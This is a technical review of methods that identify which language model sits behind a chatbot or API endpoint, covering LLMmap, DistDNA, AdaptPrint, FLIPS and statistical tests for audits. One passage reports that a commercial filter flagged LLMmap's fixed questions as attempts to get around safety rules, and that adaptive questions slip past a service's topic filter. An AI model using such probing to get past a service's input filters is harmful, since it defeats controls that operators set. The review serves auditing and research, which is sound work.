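Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on 42 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. They simulated applications by combining each model with different temperatures, 60 system prompts and, in a fifth of cases, a template that added retrieved documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used half of the system prompts and templates for training and the other half for testing, so LLMmap had to identify each model in settings absent from its training data. An outsider who can't see an application's system prompt is in the same situation.

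The closed-set classifier identified the right model 95.35% of the time. Its accuracy reached about 90% with three questions and levelled off after eight. The database search, used in place of the classifier, was 91.07% accurate.

Both figures are for models that the network had trained on. To imitate a new release, Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 41 of the 42 models, then enrolled the remaining one and tried to identify it. They did this for each model in turn, and average accuracy was 81.26%. The network is less reliable at telling a model from similar ones when it hasn't trained on that model. The researchers call this the main way people would use such a tool, so 81.26% is the most relevant of the three figures for anyone maintaining a database. In a further test, they enrolled ten models that had been used neither to train the network nor to choose the questions, and accuracy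 was 81.69%.

The correct name was in the database in all of these tests.

### LLMmap on newer models

Three papers from 2026 have run LLMmap on other collections of models, and it did worse in all of them.

Li and colleagues tested LLMmap on 12 models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, each under 18 system prompts, for a total of 216 cases. LLMmap ranked the correct model first among 27 candidates in 36.6% of cases. The setup put LLMmap at a slight disadvantage because the reference signatures came from a single general system prompt, while LLMmap is designed to average over several. Accuracy rose to 57.4% when Li and colleagues built the references from all the other system prompts, but the task was also easier because there were only 12 candidates.

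*DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMmap on 115 mostly small open models, varying only the sampling settings. LLMmap named 63.55% correctly, even though it could average ten sets of answers for each target. Many of these are base models, which have not been trained as assistants and so have no habitual refusal or account of their own origins. Several of LLMmap's questions depend on one or the other. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could name the parent of each of 22 altered models. It ranked the right parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11. LLMmap was not designed for that task, so this is weaker evidence about how well it names a model that is itself in the database.

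Hu and colleagues and *Beyond QA Matching* both used the network that Pasquini and colleagues had released, without retraining it. Their results show that the 2024 tool is out of date, but not how well the same design would do with a network trained on current models. None of the three papers reports that experiment.

### Storing many answers to each question

LLMmap sends each question once, but a model's answers vary, so another approach is to ask repeatedly and store how the answers are distributed.

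Parikh's one-word method is the simplest example. The database is a table of counts that shows how often each model gave each answer to questions such as "Name a smell". Each candidate model m gets the score

Σ log [ ( n_m(c, a) + 0.1 ) / ( N_m(c) + 0.1 V_c ) ]

where the sum runs over the answers received. For question c, n_m(c, a) is the number of times the model gave answer a, N_m(c) is the number of times it answered at all, and V_c is one more than the number of different answers that all models gave. The 0.1 prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out. Suppose that V_c is 20 and the database holds six answers per model. If one model said "petrichor" four times out of six, the fraction is 4.1/8, or about 0.51. For a model that never said it, the fraction is 0.1/8, or about 0.01. One "petrichor" therefore favours the first model by a factor of 41, and a few such answers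 can settle the matter.

Using the rare answers makes identification more accurate. On the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times, this score identified the right model from forty answers 92% of the time. Counting how often the answers matched each model's most common answer identified it 76% of the time. Comparing answer frequencies with a standard distance identified it only 65% of the time, because one answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution.

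Adding a model to the database requires asking it 96 questions eight times each, or 768 short calls. These would cost about 15 cents at the average price in Parikh's audit of open models. In a blinded test, profiles built through OpenRouter correctly identified all ten models that Parikh queried through another host, DeepInfra. With only ten cases, however, the true identification rate could be as low as 69%. All the data were collected at temperature 1, so the method's accuracy at other temperatures is unknown.

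DistDNA does something similar with longer answers. It asks 20 ordinary questions four times each and embeds all 80 answers. For each question it then compares the target's set of answers, A, with a stored set, B:

D² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

The function k is near 1 for two very similar answers and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The first two terms measure how alike the answers are within each set, and the last measures how alike they are across the sets. If A and B are identical, D² is zero. DistDNA averages D² over the 20 questions and returns the model whose stored answers give the lowest average. It uses no classifier, so adding a model to the database only requires storing its answers.

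A database needs several stored sets per model, because changing the sampling settings can alter the answers as much as changing the model does. Hu and colleagues measured the distance between fingerprints on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint by 0.975 on average, while the average distance between two models of the same family was 0.943. They therefore stored eight sets per model, using different temperatures and values of top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. In a smaller test with 30 models and a trained classifier, storing eight sets instead of one raised accuracy from 82.21% to 98.96%.

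On the 115 small models, DistDNA's nearest-neighbour search was right 81.29% of the time. In Hu and colleagues' test on 86 live services, including versions of DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, it correctly named 448 of 516 targets, or 86.82%. This is some of the best evidence that retrieval works on current models. However, neither test changed the system prompt between enrolment and search, and LLMmap did very poorly under that change in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

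For the same total number of queries, Parikh's method did slightly better with forty questions asked once (92.5%) than with twenty asked twice (90.7%). DistDNA, again with 30 models and a trained classifier, did better with repetition, reaching 99.77% with five questions asked 16 times and 92.37% with 80 questions asked once. The difference is probably due to answer length. Repeating a question helps more when the answer is a paragraph, because paragraphs vary so much between runs that one sample gives a poor idea of what the model usually writes, while a one-word answer is often the same every time.

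### AdaptPrint

AdaptPrint (Li et al., August 2026) builds its later prompts from the target's earlier answers. Li and colleagues argue that a hidden system prompt may be much longer than the user's question and can easily dominate the reply. A long passage in the target's own words gives a candidate model more context. If the candidate is the same model, it should continue the passage in much the same way as the target would.

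An auxiliary LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, first writes a question suited to the service. For a shopping assistant, this might be a request for a product comparison that weighs a buyer's preferences against practical constraints and long-term use. The question should have a fairly predictable line of reasoning but allow some freedom in wording. AdaptPrint sends it to the target and then makes three kinds of comparison.

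In direct probing, every candidate answers the same question with a neutral system prompt at temperature zero. AdaptPrint compares each candidate's answer with the target's.

Continuation probing cuts the target's answer at three points. Each candidate receives the text before a cut and has to continue it, and AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the target actually wrote. To choose the cuts, a small local model reads the answer and gives each position i the score

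c_i = ℓ₁ (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are its two highest logits for the next token. The score is high where one token is the clear favourite, so different candidates should at least start their continuations in the same way. AdaptPrint ignores the first and last quarters of the answer, averages the scores over ten-token windows, sorts the positions into three groups by rank and takes the best from each.

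In follow-up probing, the auxiliary LLM reads the target's answer and writes a second question about it. AdaptPrint then sends the first question, the target's answer and the new question to the target and all the candidates, and compares their replies.

The similarity score for each comparison averages the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which reflects meaning, and the Jaccard similarity of their short word sequences, which is the number of sequences the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. For each candidate, AdaptPrint drops the lowest of the three continuation scores and averages the remaining two with the direct and follow-up scores. It then returns the candidate with the highest average.

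Wording helps identify a model, but it also causes errors. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was the hardest model to identify, mainly because it writes very long answers, and the extra text lowers the Jaccard score. When Li and colleagues switched to a measure that ignores the extra length, AdaptPrint identified MiMo in 13 of 18 cases. But applying that measure to every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%, so they kept the Jaccard score.

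### AdaptPrint's accuracy and cost

With three initial questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 80.6% of the 216 cases, and in the top five in 92.1%. The strongest baseline was ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*, which estimates how a model's answers change when its input changes slightly. ZeroPrint reached 48.1% and LLMmap 36.6%. Gao and colleagues' equality test reached only 7.5%, but it was designed to detect whether two sources differ, and it often gave many candidates the same score.

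AdaptPrint's lead is much smaller when the baselines have better references. With 12 candidates and reference answers from all the other system prompts, ZeroPrint rose to 78.2% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%. AdaptPrint also depends on asking several questions. With only one question, its accuracy in this version was between 72.2% and 78.7%, which is no real improvement on ZeroPrint.

AdaptPrint sends most of its queries to the candidates. For each initial question, it sends two queries to the target and five to every candidate: one direct, three continuations and one follow-up. Three questions and 27 candidates therefore require 6 queries to the target and 405 to the candidates. Li and colleagues put the cost at about $0.044 per target, which is hardly a problem at this scale. The cost would grow with the number of candidates, though, and nothing carries over to the next search because the prompts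 contain the previous target's words.

For the same reason, AdaptPrint has no database like LLMmap's. LLMmap can still recognize a model that its developer has withdrawn, if someone enrolled it before then. AdaptPrint requires every candidate to be running during the search. It also requires the target to stay the same between the two queries, which may not happen if a service routes requests to several models.

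### Do adaptive questions beat fixed ones?

The best evidence for adapting prompts to the target's answers comes from Li and colleagues' ablation, in which they removed parts of the method. Direct probing alone was right 61.6% of the time, continuation alone 66.2%, and follow-up alone 67.6%. The full method, which combines all three, was right 80.6% of the time. Adapting the prompts does seem to help, but the full method also makes more comparisons, and some of the gain would probably come from asking any additional questions. Giving direct probing as many queries as the full method would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues don't report that experiment.

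Choosing the cutting points carefully matters less. In a test on 12 targets and five of the system prompts, random cuts lowered the accuracy of continuation probing from 53.3% to 48.3%, a difference of three cases out of 60.

A second argument for adapting the questions is that a service can recognize and block fixed ones. One commercial filter flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to get around safety rules. Another filter, which checks whether a message fits the purpose of the service, rejected LLMmap's questions in 133 of 144 combinations of question and system prompt, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions. In their own tests, Pasquini and colleagues found that LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half when an application replaced its answers to two types of question, those that draw refusals and those that draw statements of identity.

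But harmless questions can also be fixed in advance. Pasquini and colleagues retrained LLMmap on 30 everyday instructions drawn at random from a public dataset, such as requests to recommend a film, and it still reached about 90% on the 2024 models. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that trained classifiers can name the base model behind a chatbot with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. Each everyday question provides less information, so an investigator needs more of them. A service that accepts only questions about its own subject would still reject many of them, so AdaptPrint's tailored questions have a clear advantage there.

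Choosing fixed questions well makes up some of the difference. Parikh selected questions on one half of each model's answers and tested them on the other half. Ten selected questions, asked twice each, identified 81.1% of models, against 67.5% for ten random ones. With 25 questions, the figures were closer, at 97.1% and 92.7%. The particular questions hardly mattered, since only four of the first ten chosen were the same for both halves. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to select questions. A program adds one question at a time from a pool of 50 and receives a reward at the end for high accuracy with few questions. The method is not adaptive, because the selection is finished before the target gives its first answer.

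The number of questions can be adjusted too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe IRIS, which identifies models from the random digits and strings they produce on request. Before contacting the suspect endpoint, IRIS runs a short trial on known models to measure how quickly errors fall as answers accumulate. It fits the line

log(1 − AUC(m)) ≈ a − I·m

where m is the number of answers and I is the rate of improvement for a given pair of models. Suppose that the error, 1 − AUC, is 20% after one answer and the target is 1%. If each further answer halves the error, six answers are enough. If each one removes only a fifth of it, the auditor needs 15. IRIS adds a safety margin and fixes the number before the audit begins. In a test on six Qwen3 models, setting the number separately for each pair met the accuracy target for 87% of pairs, against 73% when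 a fixed rule spent the same total. Unlike LLMmap, IRIS has to train its classifier again whenever someone enrols a model.

None of these methods uses the answers so far to choose a next question that would separate the remaining candidates. AdaptPrint comes closest, but it runs the same three comparisons on all 27 candidates even if the first answer has already made most of them unlikely.

| Method | Answers from the target | Work to add a model | Correct model ranked first | What varied in the test |
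|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | Eight questions under several configurations | 81.26% of 42 models from 2024, each left out of training | System prompt, sampling settings, prompt templates |
| One-word answers (Parikh) | 40 | 768 one-word answers | 92.5% among 94 models | Random draws at temperature 1 |
| DistDNA | 80 | 640 answers at eight settings | 81.29% among 115 small open models; 86.82% among 86 live services | Temperature and top-p |
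| AdaptPrint | 6 | None in advance; 15 new queries to each candidate per search | 80.6% among 27 models | 18 system prompts |

The accuracies in the table can't be compared directly, because the studies tested different lists of models under different conditions. For example, Parikh's 92.5% comes from answers collected without a system prompt, and AdaptPrint's 80.6% comes from services with long and varied system prompts. Parikh's conditions are closer to those of an auditor who can query an endpoint directly, while AdaptPrint's are closer to those of someone investigating a finished chatbot whose operator has added instructions.

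## Can a system tell that a model is missing from its database?

Current systems detect some missing models, but they fail to flag many whose close relatives are in the database, and they mistakenly reject some models that are in it.

To name a model, a system only has to rank the models in its database by their distance from the target. The search succeeds if the right model is closest, whether its distance is 0.1 or 0.6. A long system prompt may move the target away from all the stored fingerprints, but the right model can still be the closest. To answer "none of these", the system also needs a threshold, a distance beyond which it rejects even the nearest model. Its designers have to choose that threshold without any answers from the missing models, because they would have added those models to the database if they had their answers.

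A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also makes a system reject more correct ones. Li and colleagues tested this with AdaptPrint by deleting the right model from the list of candidates, so that any match would be false. With a higher threshold, AdaptPrint rejected more of these targets, but it also accepted fewer correct matches when the right model was on the list.

A single threshold works better for some models than for others. Hu and colleagues measured distances between fingerprints on a scale from 0 to 1. Two batches of answers from one model at the same settings were 0.728 apart on average, while the average distance between models of the same family ranged from 0.913 to 0.996 across nine families. A small change in temperature can move a model's fingerprint just as far, so a threshold loose enough to allow for it would also accept many other models from the same family.

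### LLMmap's detector for unseen models

Pasquini and colleagues first considered a fixed limit on the distance to the nearest signature, but it proved unreliable because the typical nearest distance varied from model to model. They added a second classifier, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), which uses the target's distances to all the stored signatures to label the target "seen" or "unseen".

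The random forest receives six summary statistics of those distances: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, standard deviation and entropy. Suppose two targets are both 0.2 away from their nearest signature. The first is about 0.6 from the other signatures, and the second about 0.25. The minimum distance is the same for both, but only the first target has a match that stands out. Summaries also keep the number of inputs fixed as the database grows, so the random forest doesn't have to be retrained after each new entry.

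To train the detector, Pasquini and colleagues calculated each of their 42 models' distances to the signatures in the database twice, once with the model's own signature included and once without it, so half of the training cases were "seen" and half "unseen". The "unseen" cases imitate a new model imperfectly, because LLMmap's main network had already trained on all 42 models and learned to tell them apart.

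A more realistic test used ten models from 2024 that had not been used in training, including IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, Falcon3 10B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, again with and without their signatures in the database. The random forest was right 82.30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure would mean less if missing models were rare. Pasquini and colleagues expect them to matter only briefly after each release, until someone adds the new model. Suppose one target in 20 is missing and the detector is wrong 17.7% of the time on both missing and enrolled models. Only about one "unseen" answer in five would then be correct. But missing models may be more common than Pasquini and colleagues assume, because nobody outside a company can enrol its private fine-tuned models.

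Five of the ten test models had relatives among the original 42. When LLMmap misidentified one of those five, it usually named a model from the same family or a derivative of one. The detector may well have done poorly on those five too, but Pasquini and colleagues give only one accuracy figure for all ten.

### How FLIPS identifies an instance

FLIPS, which Richardeau and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is designed to identify the instance as well as the model. Its intended user is a regulator who audits an instance and stores its fingerprint with the results. If a deployed instance later matches that fingerprint, the regulator reuses the audit. Otherwise, the regulator enrols it as a new instance. A false match is serious because the regulator would then apply one instance's results to another that nobody has audited.

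FLIPS asks the target for a sequence of 500 symbols drawn at random from two tokens, such as "car" and "sun", then turns every "car" into 0 and every "sun" into 1. To produce a good random sequence, the model would have to give the two words nearly equal probabilities at every step. Richardeau and colleagues examined these probabilities in several models and found that, for most word pairs, one word was more than twice as likely as the other at over three quarters of the steps. The sequence therefore mostly follows the model's own pattern, which changes with the weights, the system prompt and the temperature.

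FLIPS describes each sequence with 57 statistics. Thirty-one come from a set of tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for checking random-number generators. They measure, for example, the balance of zeros and ones and how often the sequence switches between them. Another 25 describe how each bit depends on the bits before it and how the sequence begins. The last is the sequence's length.

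A classifier called XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors, turns these statistics into a probability for every enrolled instance. FLIPS combines the target's answers by adding up the logarithms:

s_k = Σᵢ log p(m_k | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the set of statistics for answer i, and s_k is the total score of instance m_k. Small advantages multiply across answers, so if the right instance is typically 1.2 times as probable as a rival on each answer, it leads by about 340 to 1 after 32 answers.

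A general classifier first picks the model, and then a second classifier, trained only on that model's instances, picks the configuration. The second step is harder. FLIPS misidentifies the model 1% as often as random guessing would, and the system prompt 25% as often.

The benchmark has 237 instances. Each of the 25 open models appears at four temperatures without a system prompt, and at temperature 1.0 with four different system prompts. The other 37 instances are quantized and refusal-free copies. Richardeau and colleagues collected 300 sequences from each instance to train the classifiers.

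When every instance was enrolled, FLIPS identified the target correctly 60.1% of the time with eight queries, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. LLMmap, retrained to recognize the same instances, never exceeded 33.4%. The comparison somewhat favours FLIPS, because LLMmap had only 40 training samples per instance and at most eight queries. But LLMmap's accuracy barely changed after four queries, so more queries would probably not have closed the gap.

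Some configurations are much easier to recognize than others. FLIPS identified instances at temperature 0.4 in 97.7% of cases. The rates were only 57.3% and 55.0% for two system prompts that differed in one word, telling the model it was speaking with a "Conservative" or a "Liberal" person.

### Setting a threshold with simulated unseen instances

FLIPS learns when to answer "Unseen" by treating some enrolled instances as missing. Richardeau and colleagues divide the enrolled instances into ten groups and set each group aside in turn. They train a classifier on the other nine groups, then give it sequences from the missing group and new sequences from the instances it was trained on. This classifier has had no training on the instances treated as unseen, whereas the main network of LLMmap's detector had been trained on the models treated as missing.

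FLIPS then computes 38 statistics of the classifier's output in each case, such as the gap between the two highest scores and the share of answers that rank the winning instance first. A logistic regression combines these into q, the probability that the target is unseen. FLIPS answers "Unseen" if q is at least a threshold τ. Richardeau and colleagues set τ at the median q of the simulated unseen samples, so that the system flags half of them.

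A further test left 23 of the 237 instances out of the database and was repeated for five random selections. The system flagged 41.1% of the samples from unseen instances, somewhat below the intended 50%, possibly because the final classifier trains on more data than the classifiers used to set the threshold and so gives higher confidence scores. Only 22.9% of the flags were correct, compared with 9.6% expected from random flagging.

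The AUC was only 0.684, because the q values of unseen and enrolled samples overlap heavily. A different threshold could catch more unseen instances, but it would also reject many more enrolled ones.

Overall accuracy, counting both correct names and correct "Unseen" answers, was 65.9%. Without the "Unseen" answer, FLIPS would have scored about 69% on the same mixture, because enrolled samples made up 90.4% of the test and it would name roughly 76.6% of them correctly. The detector therefore loses more correct names than it gains in correct rejections. It could still be worthwhile for a regulator, because an unnecessary new audit may do less harm than a missed change.

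### Unseen instances with close relatives

Most of the missed instances closely resembled one in the database. Richardeau and colleagues compared instances on four attributes: base model, quantization, temperature and system prompt. For 90.9% of the unseen samples, the enrolled instance that FLIPS ranked most likely differed from the true one in only one attribute. For example, if a model at temperature 0.8 is missing, the same model at 0.6 is probably in the database and gives very similar sequences.

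To measure the effect, they kept the same unseen instances but removed every enrolled instance that differed from one of them in a single attribute. Here they counted a copy of a model with refusals removed as a version of its parent. The AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Some of the remaining enrolled instances shared a base model with an unseen one but differed in both temperature and system prompt, so an entirely new model might be even easier to detect.

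This helps to explain the poor results, but an investigator can't use it to improve them, because nobody can choose how different the next unseen instance will be. These near misses hardly matter to a customer who only wants to know the checkpoint. But a regulator needs to notice when an operator replaces a safe system prompt with a harmful one, which changes only one attribute.

### The error in the first version of FLIPS

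The original FLIPS paper, from June 2026, reported about 96% accuracy when every instance was enrolled and 90% when some were unseen. An erratum in the November 2026 revision traces the 96% figure to a data leak. Richardeau and colleagues credit Marco Romanelli, Georg Pichler and Pablo Piantanida with reporting the error.

Some of the NIST tests give no result if a sequence fails a precondition, such as having roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones. Only 2 to 3% of the values were missing, and an affected sequence typically lacked one of the 29 statistics then in use. The code replaced each missing value with the average of that statistic for the instance that produced the sequence. It calculated this average before splitting the data into training and test sets.

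The same number therefore appeared in both sets and acted as a label. If the average for one instance was 0.48317, for example, the classifier could learn to identify that instance by this exact value. About three quarters of the sequences contained at least one such value, so a set of eight sequences was almost certain to contain one that identified the instance.

Without the leak, the original method's accuracy with eight queries falls from 96.2% to 24.6%, which is lower than that of LLMmap, a method the first version had seemed to beat easily. The leak had also made zeros and ones look like a poor choice of symbols. Models produce better random sequences with those digits than with arbitrary words, so fewer tests failed and fewer values leaked. In the corrected results, the digits work about as well as the average word pair.

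The revision also uses 300 training sequences per instance instead of 40, adds 28 statistics and the two-step classifier, and combines the answers differently. These changes raise accuracy with eight queries from 24.6% to 60.1%. The open-set figure falls from 90% to 65.9%, but this difference reflects both the correction of the leak and the changes to the method. Richardeau and colleagues don't report how the old method would have done on unseen instances without the leak, so the effect of each is unclear.

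### Easy to name, hard to reject

A model that is very easy to recognize when it is in the database can be almost impossible to flag as unknown when it is missing. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) found this with browser agents, which are LLMs that operate a web browser for a user. A script on each page recorded how 14 models clicked, scrolled and typed while they answered questions on Wikipedia or shopped on Amazon. An XGBoost classifier tried to identify the model from 41 features of each session, without seeing any text the model had written.

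With all 14 models enrolled, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest to identify on average. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 96.1% on one of the four sets of tasks. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" is this single result. The average F1 score over all 14 models ranged from 72.6% to 79.4%, depending on the set of tasks.

Lugoloobi and colleagues then left out each model in turn, trained the classifier on the other 13, and tested how well it could separate the missing model's sessions from the rest. Most models had AUCs above 0.60. Seed had 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets of tasks, which is worse than guessing. An AUC of 0.38 means that a session from Seed usually looked more familiar than one from an enrolled model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest AUC, 0.84, though it ranked only third for identification on the same tasks when it was enrolled.

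Suppose, for example, that two enrolled models pause for about 2 and 5 seconds between clicks. A classifier can separate them with a cut-off at 3.5 seconds. A missing model that pauses for 20 seconds resembles neither, but its pauses are well above the cut-off, so the classifier confidently gives it the slower model's name. Once someone enrols the 20-second model, it becomes the easiest of the three to recognize. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't test whether this happened with Seed, although timing was the most important information for their classifier.

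The classifier's confidence depends on how much better one enrolled model fits than the others, so it can be high even when none of them fits well. A closed-set score therefore can't replace a test on models missing from the database.

A model in the database can also look unfamiliar. In a test with six models, Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the software that connects the model to the browser, and identification fell to about chance. A rule for rejecting unknown models would have to recognize such a session as coming from a known model, even though it may look no more familiar than one from an unknown model.

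### Newer results on rejection

DistDNA, the method that stores many answers to each question, also often misidentifies models that are missing from its database. Hu and colleagues set its threshold to accept about 95% of the targets that were in the database. With a plain distance threshold, it also accepted, and so wrongly named, 83.5% of the targets that were not. Adding a trained classifier to decide whether to accept the nearest match reduced this to 52.2%, and slightly fewer targets that were in the database were rejected. Using more than the nearest distance therefore helps here, as it did for LLMmap.

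*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) reports much better results. Its method lets a website identify the model behind a visiting agent by replacing the usual test for human visitors with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek V4 Flash picked red in all 20 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 picked blue in all 20. With 20 models enrolled and five missing, and a threshold intended to reject 5% of enrolled targets, CAPTA detected 89.9% of the missing ones and still named 94.7% of the enrolled ones correctly.

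| Method | What was missing | Missing targets rejected | Enrolled targets wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap's detector | Ten models from 2024 | No separate figure; 82.30% of all decisions were correct | No separate figure |
| FLIPS | 23 of 237 instances | 41.1% | About 15% |
| DistDNA, distance threshold | Models outside the database | 16.5% | 4.96% |
| DistDNA, trained classifier | Models outside the database | 47.8% | 3.79% |
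| CAPTA | 5 of 25 models | 89.9% | 5% (target rate) |

CAPTA probably has two advantages. Many models give almost the same answer every time, so a few unexpected choices are enough to make every enrolled model unlikely. Its task is also easier than that of FLIPS, because it distinguishes 25 models from ten families, while FLIPS has to distinguish configurations of the same model. But Yan and colleagues tested only five missing models, and the result could depend heavily on which five they chose. In the browser study, a test with only Seed missing would have suggested that detection was impossible, while a test with only GPT-5.4 missing would have suggested that it worked fairly well.

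## How does a permutation test check whether two endpoints serve the same model?

To run a permutation test, an auditor pools the replies from two endpoints, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often these groups differ at least as much as the original two. If they rarely do, the auditor concludes that the endpoints have different output distributions.

A permutation test gets its threshold from the replies being compared, so it needs no assumptions about what a model's replies look like. It also needs no other models to set the threshold, unlike a detector for unseen models, whose designers must use other models to choose one in advance. The permutation test has a narrower use, though, because the auditor must already have a trusted reference model.

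### Exchangeability

Suppose an auditor asks a question four times at the reference model and four times at an endpoint. If both serve the same instance, and each reply is an independent draw, then the labels "reference" and "endpoint" tell the auditor nothing about the replies. Given these eight replies, every way of attaching four labels of each kind was equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, state it for k replies from each source: under the null hypothesis, and for every reordering π,

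(y₁, …, y₂ₖ) has the same joint distribution as (y_π(1), …, y_π(2k))

Some relabellings make the two groups look more alike than others do. But if the null hypothesis is true, all labellings are equally likely, so the real one should not stand out.

Exchangeability depends on how the auditor collects the replies. If the reference model received mostly coding questions and the endpoint mostly requests for poems, their replies would differ even if the models were identical. Gao and colleagues avoid this by drawing the prompts for both sources at random from the same list and keeping each reply with its prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) send each prompt a fixed number of times and shuffle the labels only among replies to the same prompt. The conversation before the prompt has to match too. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a model's answers late in a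 long chat can differ from its answers in a fresh one.

The auditor also has to shuffle the replies themselves, not the similarity scores between pairs of replies. Rauba and colleagues point out that these scores are correlated and therefore not exchangeable. For example, if one reply is very odd, all of its scores will be low.

### The procedure and its p-value

The test has four steps:

1. Collect N replies from each source and compute a statistic T that measures how much the two groups differ.
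2. Pool the 2N replies, divide them at random into two groups of N, and compute T again.
3. Repeat step 2 m times, and let b be the number of random divisions in which T is at least as large as it was for the real groups.
4. Compute p = (b + 1) / (m + 1), and reject the null hypothesis if p is at most the significance level α.

The auditor can use almost any statistic. For endpoints that return log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues average each token's log probability over each source's replies, then use the mean absolute difference between the two sources' averages.

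The two 1s in the formula count the real division as one of the possible divisions. Leaving them out gives b/m, which looks like the natural estimate but makes false alarms too common, as Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show. If there are no ties, the real value of T is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all m + 1 values. It therefore comes first, with b = 0, once in every m + 1 honest tests. The uncorrected formula then gives a p-value of zero, as though such a result were impossible under the null hypothesis. With b/m, the true false-alarm rate is

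(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 100 permutations, the number in the example code for Gao and colleagues' software package, an auditor who used b/m would have a false-alarm rate of 5.9% at the 5% level and 2.0% at the 1% level.

This error is small in a single test but serious in a large survey, because about one honest endpoint in 101 would get a p-value of exactly zero and be rejected even under the strictest Bonferroni correction.

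By contrast, the corrected p-value can't go below 1/101, or about 1%, with 100 permutations, however different the two sources are. An auditor who splits a 1% significance level across three sets of prompts needs about 300 permutations for any result to pass. Having too few replies also limits how low the p-value can go. One of Tian's tests compares a single reply with four reference replies, which allows only five labellings, so p is always at least 20%.

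### A worked example

Two endpoints receive the request "Pick a number from 1 to 50" four times each. Endpoint A answers 42, 42, 42, 37 and endpoint B answers 47, 47, 47, 42. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two replies are. The exact-match kernel gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The statistic is

T = (share of matching pairs within A) + (share within B) − 2 × (share of matching pairs between A and B)

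Each endpoint's four answers form six pairs, and three of the six match, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Between the endpoints there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and three match, because B's single 42 matches each of A's three. So T = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 3/16 = 0.625.

With only eight answers, the auditor can go through all 70 ways of dividing them into two groups of four, and doesn't need random shuffles. There are only four kinds of division:

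| One group | Other group | Number of divisions | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 42, 42, 42 | 47, 47, 47, 37 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 42, 42, 42, 37 | 47, 47, 47, 42 | 8 | 0.625 |
| 42, 42, 42, 47 | 42, 47, 47, 37 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 42, 42, 47, 47 | 42, 42, 47, 37 | 36 | −0.25 |

The average of T over all 70 divisions is exactly zero. Ten divisions, including the real one, give a T of at least 0.625, so p = 10/70, or about 0.14. The formula gives the same result, since nine of the other 69 divisions reach 0.625 and (9 + 1)/(69 + 1) = 10/70.

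B's most common number never appears among A's answers, but randomly assigned labels would produce a division at least this uneven one time in seven. The test therefore can't reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

More answers in the same proportions would change the result. If A answered 42 six times and 37 twice, and B answered 47 six times and 42 twice, only 186 of the 12,870 divisions would be as uneven as the real one, and p would be about 0.014. With three answers from each endpoint, no result could be significant, because there are only 20 divisions and each has a mirror image with the same T, so p is at least 2/20.

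The possible p-values for the eight answers in the example are 2.9%, 14%, 49% and 100%. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects only in the most extreme case, so its actual false-alarm rate for this pool is 2.9%. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, note that permutation tests are often slightly too cautious in this way when the data can take only a few values. An auditor could raise the false-alarm rate to 5% by rejecting some of the borderline cases at random, but few providers would accept a verdict decided by a random draw.

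Hemerik and Goeman also prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below α when the auditor uses random permutations, on two conditions. The real labelling must be among those counted, and the allowed relabellings must form a mathematical group, which requires, among other things, that applying one after another always gives a relabelling in the same set. Ordinary shuffling meets the second condition, but "balanced" permutations, in which each new group takes exactly half its members from each original group, do not. They leave out the divisions that most resemble the real one, even though they seem to mix the answers more thoroughly. In the example, none of the 36 balanced divisions reaches 0.625. Counting the real division as well gives p = 1/37, or 0.027, so an auditor who used only balanced permutations would wrongly report a significant difference.

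### Maximum Mean Discrepancy

The statistic in the example is a simple case of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for comparing samples of almost any kind of data. The idea is to describe each reply by a list of features, average the lists for each source, and measure the distance between the two averages. The auditor doesn't have to write the lists out, because the kernel k gives everything the calculation needs. For independent replies y and y′ from P and z and z′ from Q, the squared distance is

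MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

DistDNA's distance for ranking candidates has the same form. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

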